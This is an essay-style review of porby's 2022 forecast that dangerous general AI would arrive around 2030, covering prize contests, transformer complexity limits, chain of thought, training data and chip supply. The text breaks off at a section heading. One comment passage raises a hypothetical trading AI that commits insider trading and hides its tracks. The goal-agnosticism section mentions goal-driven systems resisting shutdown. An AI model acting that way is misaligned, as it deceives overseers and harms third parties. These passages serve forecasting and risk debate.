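# porby's 2022 argument that strong general AI is coming soon

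## The post, the prize and the forecast

In September 2022 a user under the name porby published a long essay called *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In it, porby predicted that dangerous general AI would arrive in about 2030, roughly half a century earlier than the date implied by the funder whose competition had prompted the essay. Because of this forecast, porby also wrote, they had moved to AI safety work, at least part time. In later posts and comments, porby discussed language models with no goals of their own and designs whose inner workings people could read.

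The argument starts from porby's claim that machine learning has already captured much of what people call intelligence with surprisingly little effort. Porby adds that everything in the field points to capturing far more of it with very little extra effort, and that anyone who tries to fit all the evidence into one consistent picture ends up with very strange-sounding conclusions.

Most of the systems porby had in mind were transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer reads a stretch of text and works out, for each position, which other parts of the text matter there. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, is a transformer. As porby points out, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have effectively the same architecture at increasing sizes.

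Such a model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its whole task is to predict the next token. To write a paragraph, it repeats this step many times, adding each new token to the input.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Forecasters track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

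A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone with a median of 2030 thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will happen after 2030, perhaps much later.

### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It expected to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars based on its beliefs about AI, and it wanted outsiders to challenge those beliefs. Nick Beckstead, then on its staff, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed them. The deadline was 23 December 2022. He stated the beliefs as probabilities for three propositions and specified which changes in those probabilities would earn $500,000.

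| Proposition | Fund's probability | Award for lowering it to | Award for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no award |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Moving the 2043 figure or the catastrophe figure below 3% or above 75% would have earned $1.5 million. Smaller awards were offered for essays that became the standard reference or critique on a question. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range predictions, could recommend entries the fund had passed over.

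The probabilities were Beckstead's own. He called them fair betting odds and did not claim to have a detailed model to support them. He described a probability density running from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail after that. This is enough to estimate his median. If the density falls linearly, it is a(2 − t/78) at t years after 2022. The area up to 2100 is then 117a, which must equal 0.6, so a is about 0.0051. The curve gives 20% by 2043, as he stated, and reaches 50% after about 60 years, in the early 2080s.

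Beckstead granted that progress in deep learning made it impossible to rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he lacked a positive argument for such short timelines that impressed him enough to move far from his other models. porby tried to give one in an essay that appeared within about a week of the announcement. A judge who came to share the essay's median would have put the probability of AGI by 2043 above 50%, past the 45% mark.

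FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the judging was finished, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid.

### What porby forecast

Besides giving a median of about 2030, porby charted how the probability spreads over the years, with a long tail after the median. While proofreading, porby wondered whether to move a little probability from the tail to 2035. Porby describes the chart as a snapshot of intuitions, and it has no rigorous derivation.

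Unless porby notes otherwise, every prediction in the essay assumes that the world stays "at least remotely normal" for the term of the prediction. For example, a war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories in 2027 would void the forecast without proving it wrong.

The post and the prize define AGI differently. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* defines it as AI capable enough to be a genuine threat to humanity's future or survival if people misuse it or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Beckstead asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job that any human can do, including management, some computer program does it for $25 an hour or less. Under his definition, AGI exists once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one that world would go through. Human extinction automatically counts as such a transformation,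 even though it might never show up as economic growth.

porby's definition concerns what a system could do, and Beckstead's concerns what AI is in fact doing to the world. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that could guide a small group through an attack deadly enough to threaten civilisation, and then keeps the model on an isolated machine. It is AGI in porby's sense. By the fund's definition it is not, since the economy runs as before and everyone is still alive. If someone stole the model and used it to wipe out humanity, the fund's definition would apply at once.

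porby called the essay's definition slightly stricter than the fund's and expected the gap in dates to be small. In the case of the locked-up model it is the looser of the two, and an outsider could not easily tell whether anyone had crossed the threshold. One commenter complained that it was loose in another way, because many technological breakthroughs could threaten human survival. The complaint has some force. porby names no task that a system must perform, so a dispute over whether AGI has arrived becomes a dispute over how dangerous a given system is.

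### Reception and the 2023 revision

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, promoted the essay to the site's curated list, a selection of posts that the editors recommend. He wrote in a notice on the essay's page that he had come back to it every few days since it appeared, and that it contained graphs and numbers he had not seen together before. Although he had some disagreements and had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about the subject, the essay moved him a bit towards shorter timelines.

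Other readers were more cautious. One found the essay persuasive but still thought AGI would not come before 2030, and shortened only their timeline beyond that year. Another saved a copy in the Internet Archive in October 2022 so that nobody could explain the prediction away if it had failed in five to fifteen years.

On 21 November 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the competition's new sponsor. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) opened eligibility to work posted after 23 September. In March 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 across six entries and kept two of the Future Fund's questions, on AGI by 2043 and on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Schukraft and Favaloro defined AGI as AI that developers can quickly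 and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They added that their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, a focus close to porby's own definition of strong AI.

For this contest, porby made "a pretty big edit" to the post. The new version, dated 29 May 2023, two days before the deadline, dropped the question of risk and covered only timelines. It updated some arguments and added a large new section, which porby redacted from the public copy. porby had already left technical detail about how to make models more capable out of the original. The original stayed on LessWrong unchanged, partly as a historical record.

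*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 submissions, and porby's essay is not among them. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Quintin Pope, for an essay on what we can learn from evolution about sudden jumps in AI capability, and to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other four prizes went to David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates.

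The result is weak evidence about whether porby was right. The contest was meant to find novel considerations that might change Open Philanthropy's views, and an entry could win with a crisp argument for a conclusion the judges rejected. Schukraft also thought that a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. However, the markets essay is a direct argument against a 2030 median, and the judges gave it a top prize.

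### The risk estimate and its fall

The 2022 essay also answered the fund's question about catastrophe, and the answer depended on when AGI arrived. The fund's 15% seemed reasonable to porby if nearly all the probability of AGI fell after 2050, and it might be slightly lower if AGI were guaranteed to take exactly 50 years. In porby's view, people would probably be fine if AGI took 100 years, but not if the architectures of 2022 somehow scaled up to AGI the next day.

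So porby drew one curve for the chance of catastrophe given AGI in each year, drew another for the chance that AGI arrives in that year, and combined them:

overall risk = sum over all years of P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe, if AGI arrives in year t)

As a made-up example, if AGI were equally likely to come in 2028 or 2060, with a risk of 80% in the early case and 10% in the late one, the overall risk would be 45%. Someone who fully accepts the fund's view of late AGI can therefore reach a much higher total just by expecting AGI sooner.

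The curve slopes downward because more time lets researchers design systems with safety in mind. porby hoped there might be a commercial reason to do so, since getting a model to do what its users want becomes harder and more valuable as tasks grow more complex. Without serious effort, porby thought, the curve would hardly fall. It starts high because porby thought developers had put almost no work into aiming current architectures, and an AGI built from one would be a draw from "a barely bounded distribution of minds".

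By December 2023 porby's overall risk estimate had fallen to about 30%. Misuse accounted for 75% to 80% of it, and porby put the chance of a technical safety failure, in which the system turns out to have dangerous aims, at about 5%. The timeline had not changed, and porby told a reader that GPT-4, released that March, was pretty much as expected. The estimate fell because porby now attached less risk to the early dates in the sum above.

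porby's view of how widely the resulting minds could vary did change. The new idea is called goal agnosticism. A system is goal agnostic if it cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. For example, a model trained purely to predict text, when given the opening of a story about a thief, will continue with what a thief would plausibly do. The thief in the story has goals, but the predictor has no preference about whether any theft takes place, and a different opening would produce different behaviour. It therefore has no reason of its own to gather resources or resist being switched off, which are the steps that make a goal-driven system dangerous.

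porby contrasts predictive training with evolution. Natural selection resembles reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the reward is rare and comes late. Such a process can produce an enormous variety of creatures, and humans ended up wanting many things besides descendants. Predictive training can constrain the resulting model much more tightly. But it cannot stop people from misusing the model, so misuse came to dominate the estimate. porby agreed with one reader that openly released models of this kind would, at the extreme, give everyone the means to end the world.

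porby had answered the worry that commercial pressure would push developers away from such tools by arguing that an optimiser whose goal nobody can specify precisely is useless as well as dangerous. Another reader found this answer incomplete, because a trading firm wants a system that pursues profit without waiting for a human. If that system discovered insider trading and covered its tracks, the harm would fall on other people, and the firm might see its mistake only when it was too late to reverse. porby replied that this was possible, but that a system would not necessarily arrive at such behaviour easily. porby expected small, visible failures to come early and, together with legal liability, to frighten careless firms into some caution before severe failures occurred, but did not offer this as a guarantee of safety.

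The objection has become stronger since then. Developers now largely use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, but porby's argument for tight bounds was about prediction. How far the 5% applies to these models depends on how much of the predictor's indifference remains after the extra training.

The December 2023 comments are also porby's latest known comments on the date. A search for statements from 2024 to 2026 about timelines found none.

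## Is intelligence computationally easier than it looked?

porby's case for 2030 starts from how little a language model can compute before it has to produce its next token. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A given transformer does a fixed amount of computation to produce one token. The amount is very large, but it does not grow when the question gets harder.
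2. Dividing whole numbers takes more work as the numbers get longer. For any given model, some division problem is therefore too long to solve in one step, however much anyone retrains it.
3. Models with this restriction nevertheless write working code and solve competition mathematics problems.
4. Much of what people called intelligence must therefore need little computation per step.
5. Systems with fewer restrictions should capture more of it.

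porby asked whether intelligence might be algorithmically simpler than integer division, and conceded that this cannot be literally true, since a generally intelligent agent should be able to divide. The serious claim is that people had overestimated how much computation stands behind abilities such as programming. Language was not the only evidence. DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer, performed 604 different tasks with one set of weights, some of them at a superhuman level. Its largest version had 0.21% as many parameters as the largest version of PaLM, a Google language model.

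One commenter found "constant time" misleading because a transformer processes every token in its input, so a longer input takes more computation. That is correct, but GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens, which limits the computation, and porby's argument requires only that such a limit exists.

Under that ceiling, the model runs short of sequential steps rather than raw arithmetic. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly 350 billion operations per token, far more than any ordinary long division requires. But it performs them in 96 layers, and the work within a layer happens largely in parallel. A method with hundreds of stages, each of which needs the result of the one before, will not fit unless the model can do many stages at once.

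### One division, done two ways

Suppose someone asks a model for the last digit of 98,765,432 ÷ 17, ignoring the remainder, and accepts only a single token in reply. The school method takes seven rounds:

| Number to divide by 17 | Digit of the answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5 | 13 |
| 137 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 165 | 9 | 12 |
| 124 | 7 | 5 |
| 53 | 3 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 | 5 |

The full answer is 5,809,731 with a remainder of 5, so the model should output "1". Each row takes the remainder from the row above and appends the next digit of the original number. To output the answer immediately by this method, the model has to compute all seven rows in one pass through its layers.

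If the model can write out the rows of the long division, each row is one small division, and the remainder stays in the text where the model can read it back. An 800-digit number would need about 800 rows, none harder than these. The weights can be the same whether or not the model writes out the rows.

porby granted that GPT-3 could memorise many results and encode a limited number of rounds internally, so retraining might stretch the length it can handle. Writing the steps out has a weakness of its own, because the model builds on whatever it has already written. If it put 12 in place of 13 in the top row, every row below could go wrong.

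### Division and the class TC⁰

Division doesn't have to be done sequentially, as it is in the school method. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits are networks of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. As the input length n increases, the number of gates may grow as fast as some polynomial, such as n³, but the number of layers must stay the same.

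Two months before porby's essay, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that standard transformers whose internal numbers have about log n bits, for an input of n tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal traced this limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers efficient to train at enormous scale. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) proved the same limit even for precision far beyond what is practical.

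Division is also in TC⁰. Dividing by y is the same as multiplying by 1/y. If we rescale y to between ½ and 1, then 1/y = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …, where u = 1 − y. For example, 1/0.8 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25. A circuit can compute the powers in parallel and then add them, if it can multiply a long list of numbers in a fixed number of layers.

Jeřábek's *Iterated multiplication in VTC⁰* (2020) credits Hesse, Allender and Barrington with the algorithm for iterated multiplication. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), researchers in 1992 did not know whether a procedure with very little memory could generate the division circuits for every input length. Hesse proved in 2001 that one could.

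porby's impossibility therefore holds for one fixed network facing ever longer numbers. It does not hold for networks that may grow wider with the input while keeping the same number of layers. In a survey from August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, cite a proof that log-precision transformers of growing width can solve every problem in TC⁰, and that includes division. If each internal number keeps a constant number of bits, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates, and division is out of reach again.

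Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that would have been better examples for porby. A log-precision transformer cannot, in general, plan a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. It also cannot solve systems of linear equations in general, unless TC⁰ contains every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Few theorists expect that, but nobody has ruled it out. These limits apply only to sufficiently large inputs, and a practical model may handle small cases easily.

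The commenter ESRogs made the main point without any circuit theory, arguing that the model's failure shouldn't surprise anyone because humans can't divide in one step either, and no finite system could do so for arbitrary integers. This is a valid objection to porby's contrast between writing programs and dividing. The contrast was also uneven, since a model makes 300 passes to write a 300-token program but only one pass in porby's division example.

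The observation that the models do a great deal within their limits still stands. porby thought that they would not have predicted this in 2016, and asked whether readers would have. That is evidence about how badly people judge the difficulty of a task, and its strength doesn't depend on GPT-3's inability to divide.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought generalizes the division table by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. In 2022 people could prompt for one by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. porby reasoned that the more incremental a text is, the less the model has to compute for each token. porby wrote that models could move beyond constant-time approximations, and that there might be no need for any other breakthrough.

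Theorists have since confirmed the part of this that concerns computing power. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, argue that without written steps the depth of the network limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. With T written steps, it can perform about T. The length of the chain matters a good deal, as Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). For log-precision transformers the main results are these:

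| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The two middle rows assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects relevant text. In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads the symbol the head wrote at that step.

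Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that extends the unlimited case to softmax attention, the kind used in practice. They also cite 2025 work by Bavandpour and colleagues, who calculated the minimum chain length that certain algorithmic tasks require. No training method would let a model solve those tasks with a shorter chain.

These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and do not show that training will find that setting. Still, they came after the essay and support porby's expectation that removing one restriction could bring a large gain.

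They also narrow what "easy" can mean. If a model needs 50,000 tokens to solve a problem, the problem as a whole was not shallow, even though each step took little computation. porby's conclusion has to be that intelligence breaks down into steps that each take little computation, and that the total is feasible.

porby had welcomed the limits of a single pass for another reason. Designers might build a useful and controllable AI out of provably weak components, as long as nothing dangerous coordinated them. A long chain of thought joins weak steps into a strong computation, so the weakness of each step offers little protection by itself.

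### Pattern matching and System 2

A commenter called nlholdem, who works in deep learning, argued that the models were all shallow, and that with nearly unlimited training data, a pattern-matcher can look just like a system that reasons deeply. porby agreed, and said a large part of the essay's point was that what shallow models can do is mostly evidence about the problem, which turned out not to be hard.

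This is a good answer to anyone who thinks pattern matching makes the results unimpressive, but a weaker argument about the future. The tasks that shallow systems had solved by 2022 necessarily had shallow solutions, so they are a poor sample of the tasks that remained.

Another commenter, mocny-chlapik, thought deep learning might yield only very good token predictors of very limited use. In reply, porby asked for an argument that transformers perform a kind of computation whose known bounds include every task they have passed and exclude the worrying ones. TC⁰ is probably the closest anyone has come to such a bound, but chain of thought takes the models past it. porby's reply was strong, though the lack of a known limit on deep learning is not the same as evidence that it has none.

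Hyperion made the narrower objection that competition problems need only short procedures. That may well be true of the problems models were solving in 2022, and it fits porby's claim that such problems demand less than people assumed. It would have counted against short timelines if models had stayed at short procedures, but they did not. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours. Later models have scored far higher.

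Florian Dietz, an AGI researcher, argued that the major hurdle still ahead was the switch from what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He said that every machine learning model of 2022 used System 1, and that researchers had merely found ways to rephrase System 2 tasks so that System 1 could handle them.

Of these objections, Dietz's comes closest to what happened next. The big gains of the following years came from models that work through a problem at length. Dietz identified the right obstacle, but it took only about two years to overcome, at least for problems with definite answers, so the objection gave little reason to expect a long delay.

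### Were reasoning models the change porby meant?

nlholdem had wished good luck to anyone hoping to add "actual reasoning", since AI researchers had spent two decades trying to build symbolic reasoning systems. porby defined the phrase by how an AI is trained, and kept the details deliberately light. In a comment of 29 September 2022, porby thought that an architecture built for actual reasoning might appear in under two years.

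OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, 17 days before the deadline. Developers train this kind of model by giving it problems with checkable answers, letting it write out a chain of thought, and adjusting its weights to make chains that end in a correct answer more likely. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in its o-series to longer chains and to reinforcement learning that improves the chains. On AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, each doubling of the computation o1 used to answer raised its accuracy by about the same number of points.

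If "architecture" means a system built to reason in many steps, porby's forecast came true almost to the month. It failed if the word means the design of the network, since transformers were still the core of essentially all large language models in August 2026.

The looser reading seems fairer. porby noted in the essay that future innovations could change a model's inputs, outputs or task, and that such changes could bring profound leaps. o1 is a good example. However, porby said only that the architecture "might" appear and never described it in public, so the forecast deserves partial credit at most.

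Some sceptics have adapted the System 2 objection to the new models. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* divides human intellectual work between a part of the brain that generates thoughts and a part that assesses them. If the two are separate, a system could become very good at producing ideas but stay poor at judging them. Reinforcement learning trains judgement to some extent, because a chain of thought in which the model catches its own mistake is more likely to earn the reward. This training is weakest where nobody can easily check the answer, such as in deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

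In 2022, one reader was more worried about reinforcement learning than about training on large datasets, because they saw no link between predicting tokens and something like overthrowing a government. porby said that October that equally fast progress in reinforcement learning would shorten the timeline further.

By that rule, the success of reasoning models should have moved porby's median to before 2030. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode recorded that January, says short timelines became widespread among other people in the AI world in early 2025, after o1 and o3. He says that later that year, forecasts became even longer than they had been before reasoning models.

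### The argument porby withheld

Porby is most alarmed, and least specific, about what would happen if designers built incremental reasoning into the architecture. The essay gives a warning instead of an explanation, and the large section that porby added in 2023 is redacted. The omission makes sense, since someone who believes a method leads to dangerous AI has good reason not to publish it.

Readers can treat the withheld part only as testimony that somebody who followed the research became alarmed enough to change their work. That deserves some weight, but Dietz and nlholdem also worked in the field and drew different conclusions. The withholding also makes the debate uneven, because porby asks people with long timelines to identify the hard problems and make predictions about them, but nobody can explain why a hidden solution would fail.

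Later research may have made public part of the argument that porby withheld. If the withheld idea was to train models to write useful chains of thought, anyone can now examine it, and it has held up well. But the idea may have been something else, such as a design that learns to encode and decode its own memory. porby pointed out that transformers cannot do this the way recurrent networks do, and such a design would also count as embracing incremental reasoning "architecturally". In that case, o1 and its successors have not tested the idea.

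## Could architecture, data or hardware hold progress back?

Even if intelligence breaks down into steps that each take little compute, developers could run out of good designs, training text or chips before they build AGI. porby considered all three and found no obstacle large enough to hold progress back for decades.

### Would progress outlast the transformer?

In 2022, many of the most surprising results in machine learning came from transformers or from systems that contained one, such as the image generator DALL-E 2. This reliance on one design could be a weakness in a forecast that strong AI is coming soon, because if transformers stopped improving, researchers might need years to find another design.

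In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby described the dominance of transformers as "an opportunistic accident". Transformers came early and were easy to train in parallel, and once companies had learned to build very large ones, they had little reason to explore anything else. porby also thought that few of the parts were essential. The original transformer had an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which produces it, but GPT-3 works without the encoder and Google's BERT works without the decoder. On this view, the structure mainly makes training more efficient, and a large enough plain network could in principle learn the same things with a strong enough optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

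Recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry a summary forward, were also an alternative to transformers. One such network, with no attention, apparently matched transformers of similar size. Nobody had yet tested it with 70 billion parameters, but porby asked how much readers would bet against it working at that size.

A commenter, Darcey, objected that somebody would already have found a better design if one existed. The objection has some weight, since a design that halved the cost of training would save any large laboratory a lot of money.

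Four years later, nothing has displaced the transformer, but transformers have changed. Many are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks and send each token through only a few of them. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with about one part in 32 active at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open model from September 2025, keeps ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers and uses a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute in the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how much those have changed.

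Darcey was right that no better design was about to replace transformers. porby needed only the weaker claim that another design could take over if transformers stalled, and hybrids such as Qwen3-Next make that more believable. But transformers never stalled, so nobody has needed a replacement. The alternatives may also be less varied than porby hoped. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proved that one popular family of recurrent models, designed to train in parallel, has the same TC⁰ limit as the transformer.

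### What the Chinchilla result changed

In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of training compute. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by showing it less text. DeepMind found that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The big models of the time were far from that ratio:

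| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the rule, beat Gopher on most tasks with a quarter of the parameters.

If parameters and training data grow together, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text, and 14 trillion good tokens are much harder to find than 1.4 trillion. porby still thought the scaling result would speed up progress, because developers could now get a better model for the same money. Hardly anyone had concentrated on data before, because adding parameters still worked, and porby expected that to change fast. The scaling rule also describes the transformers of 2022 and sets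 no limit on learning in general. People surpass GPT-3 at general reasoning without reading trillions of tokens.

porby made two dated predictions about this. The first was that at least one large model would make progress on the problem by the end of 2022. It came true in October, when Google researchers gave PaLM a little extra training with a different objective and no new sources of data. The result, U-PaLM, reached PaLM's level at about half the compute.

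The second prediction was that by the end of 2023 effectively all new leading models would include a technique aimed at the problem. Developers did start training on more data. Meta trained the smallest of its first LLaMA models, in February 2023, on about 150 tokens per parameter. Porby was probably right if that counts as a technique. If the prediction requires something more sophisticated than adding text, nobody outside the companies can check it, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training methods secret.

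porby also asked whether the field would, in 2025, see datasets as a blocker with no promising workaround, and clearly expected the answer to be no. It was no, although the worry had grown. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. In the same talk he listed synthetic data and extra computation at answering time among the possible ways forward, and reasoning models were already using the second.

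### Fossilised intelligence and the data wall

Another commenter, Roko, argued that language models learn from "fossilized" intelligence. Human writing stores the results of centuries of thinking, much as oil stores ancient sunlight, and models can use it up far faster than people add to it. Roko expected an AI winter, a long slump in progress and funding, around 2030.

Nesov estimated the size of the shortage. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for its Llama 3 model, twice the Chinchilla figure. Mixture-of-experts models need about six times as many tokens per active parameter when one part in 32 is active, which raises the ratio to 240. At that ratio, the largest models that Nesov thought developers could train in 2026, at 4 × 10²⁷ operations, would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including low-quality text that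 developers would remove.

Developers can reuse text. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, repeating a dataset about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions were still somewhat useful. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so five passes over a dataset of that size would cover nearly half of the 400 trillion. A model of 2028 or 2029 might need 1,400 trillion, which is more than the quadrillion tokens that porby half-jokingly wondered about paying people to write.

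Nesov thought that 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens might work, though probably not well. A reader in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028* doubted even the five passes, because the experiment used fewer than a trillion tokens. Very large datasets may already repeat the same content in different words, with twenty explanations of the same equation or thousands of descriptions of similar churches. Nesov replied that even unoriginal new text keeps progress going, though at an exponentially growing expense. Another commenter suggested that new text helps because a bigger dataset gives a model more examples of the rarest things in it.

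The data objection therefore proved wrong for 2025, but it could still prove right by the end of the decade. It is strongest against the view that AGI will come from training on more text. porby's argument never assumed that, but it did assume that researchers would find better ways to learn from the data they had. Nesov agreed that humans learn from far less data and that new methods could remove the shortage, but noted that those methods are not guaranteed to arrive by 2027 or 2035.

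### Counting chips in GPT-3s

porby's hardware argument uses an unusual unit, based on the computation needed to train GPT-3. An A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre chip in 2022, can perform 156 trillion operations per second at the precision porby chose. One chip would therefore need

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (156 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ seconds,

or some 760 months. A thousand chips would need about three weeks at full speed, and since chips never run at full speed for long, porby rounded this to a month. One GPT-3 unit is thus the capacity of 1,000 A100s.

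Judging by its revenue in mid-2022 and a price of about $12,500 per chip, NVIDIA was making at least three units a day. Buying 1,000 units would take about ten months of production and cost $10 billion to $15 billion. Google could afford that, since its revenue was around $70 billion in a single quarter.

Production was also growing quickly. porby used NVIDIA's data-centre revenue as a measure of demand, partly because its licence terms keep its cheaper gaming chips out of large data centres. The later figures in this table come from NVIDIA's results for October 2026 and from NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026):

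| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Rise over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | $0.151 billion | |
| July 2019 | $0.655 billion | 4.3-fold |
| July 2022 | $3.806 billion | 5.8-fold |
| July 2025 | about $41 billion | 10.8-fold |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | |

The figure for July 2025 follows from the 117% growth that NVIDIA reported a year later. It also fits the $51.2 billion that NVIDIA reported for the next quarter, a rise of 25%.

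The forecast looked wrong for a while. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue slipped to $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023, and in May 2023 porby admitted that revenue had missed expectations. Within weeks, NVIDIA reported a record $4.28 billion and forecast a much bigger next quarter. Data-centre revenue then reached $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023.

porby forecast a 20-fold rise in yearly compute production within three years. By mid-2025 revenue had risen 10.8-fold, so the forecast needed each dollar to buy about 1.9 times as much computing. Nesov puts the improvement at about 1.4 times a year, which compounds to 2.7 over three years. The total rise is then close to 30-fold, and the forecast passes with room to spare. Revenue is a rough guide, because it also depends on NVIDIA's prices and includes networking equipment, but it leaves out the chips that Google and others design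 for themselves.

By October 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was 28 times its mid-2022 level, compared with about 12 times if the earlier trend had continued. Allowing for better chips, the company now makes very roughly 400 GPT-3 units a day.

porby was careful about what such a boom implies. A surge of buying after a breakthrough could be a one-off adjustment that soon levels off. But sudden, heavy investment is more likely in a world where existing methods lead to AGI, since in that world there is money to be made without another fundamental discovery. A sustained fall in demand across manufacturers would have been some evidence against very short timelines, and it has not happened.

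### How much the hyperscalers own

porby forecast that each hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres) would have between 10,000 and 200,000 GPT-3 units by September 2027, and at least 1,000,000 by 2043.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns the world's AI chips and counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the A100's successor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chips are compared by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, or at 16-bit arithmetic if they do not support 8-bit. Nesov gives 16-bit speeds of about 1,000 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 300 trillion for an A100, so an H100 is worth about 3.3 A100s, and a GPT-3 unit is about 300 H100s. NVIDIA claimed that the H100 was four times as fast as the A100 on GPT-3-like models. Using that figure would raise the unit counts below by a fifth.

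Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. That is nearly 17,000 GPT-3 units, so Google passed the low end of porby's range well over a year early. Most of this capacity comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

The other hyperscalers in Epoch's count are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together with Google, they owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, these four averaged about 2.3 million each, or 7,700 units. The average needed to grow by only 30% in 21 months to reach 10,000 units, and after NVIDIA's sales in 2026 it probably already has, though the smallest of the four may still be below that.

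The forecast is on course, but its range is so wide that it is easy to satisfy. The top is 20 times the bottom and would give a single company three times the capacity the whole world had at the end of 2025. A fairer test is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 45,000 units. Google's capacity would have to grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and September 2027 to reach that, which is plausible at the current pace.

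The forecast for 2043 looks cautious by comparison. A million units is 60 times what Google had, and growth of 27% a year would be enough to reach that.

### Electricity, memory and money

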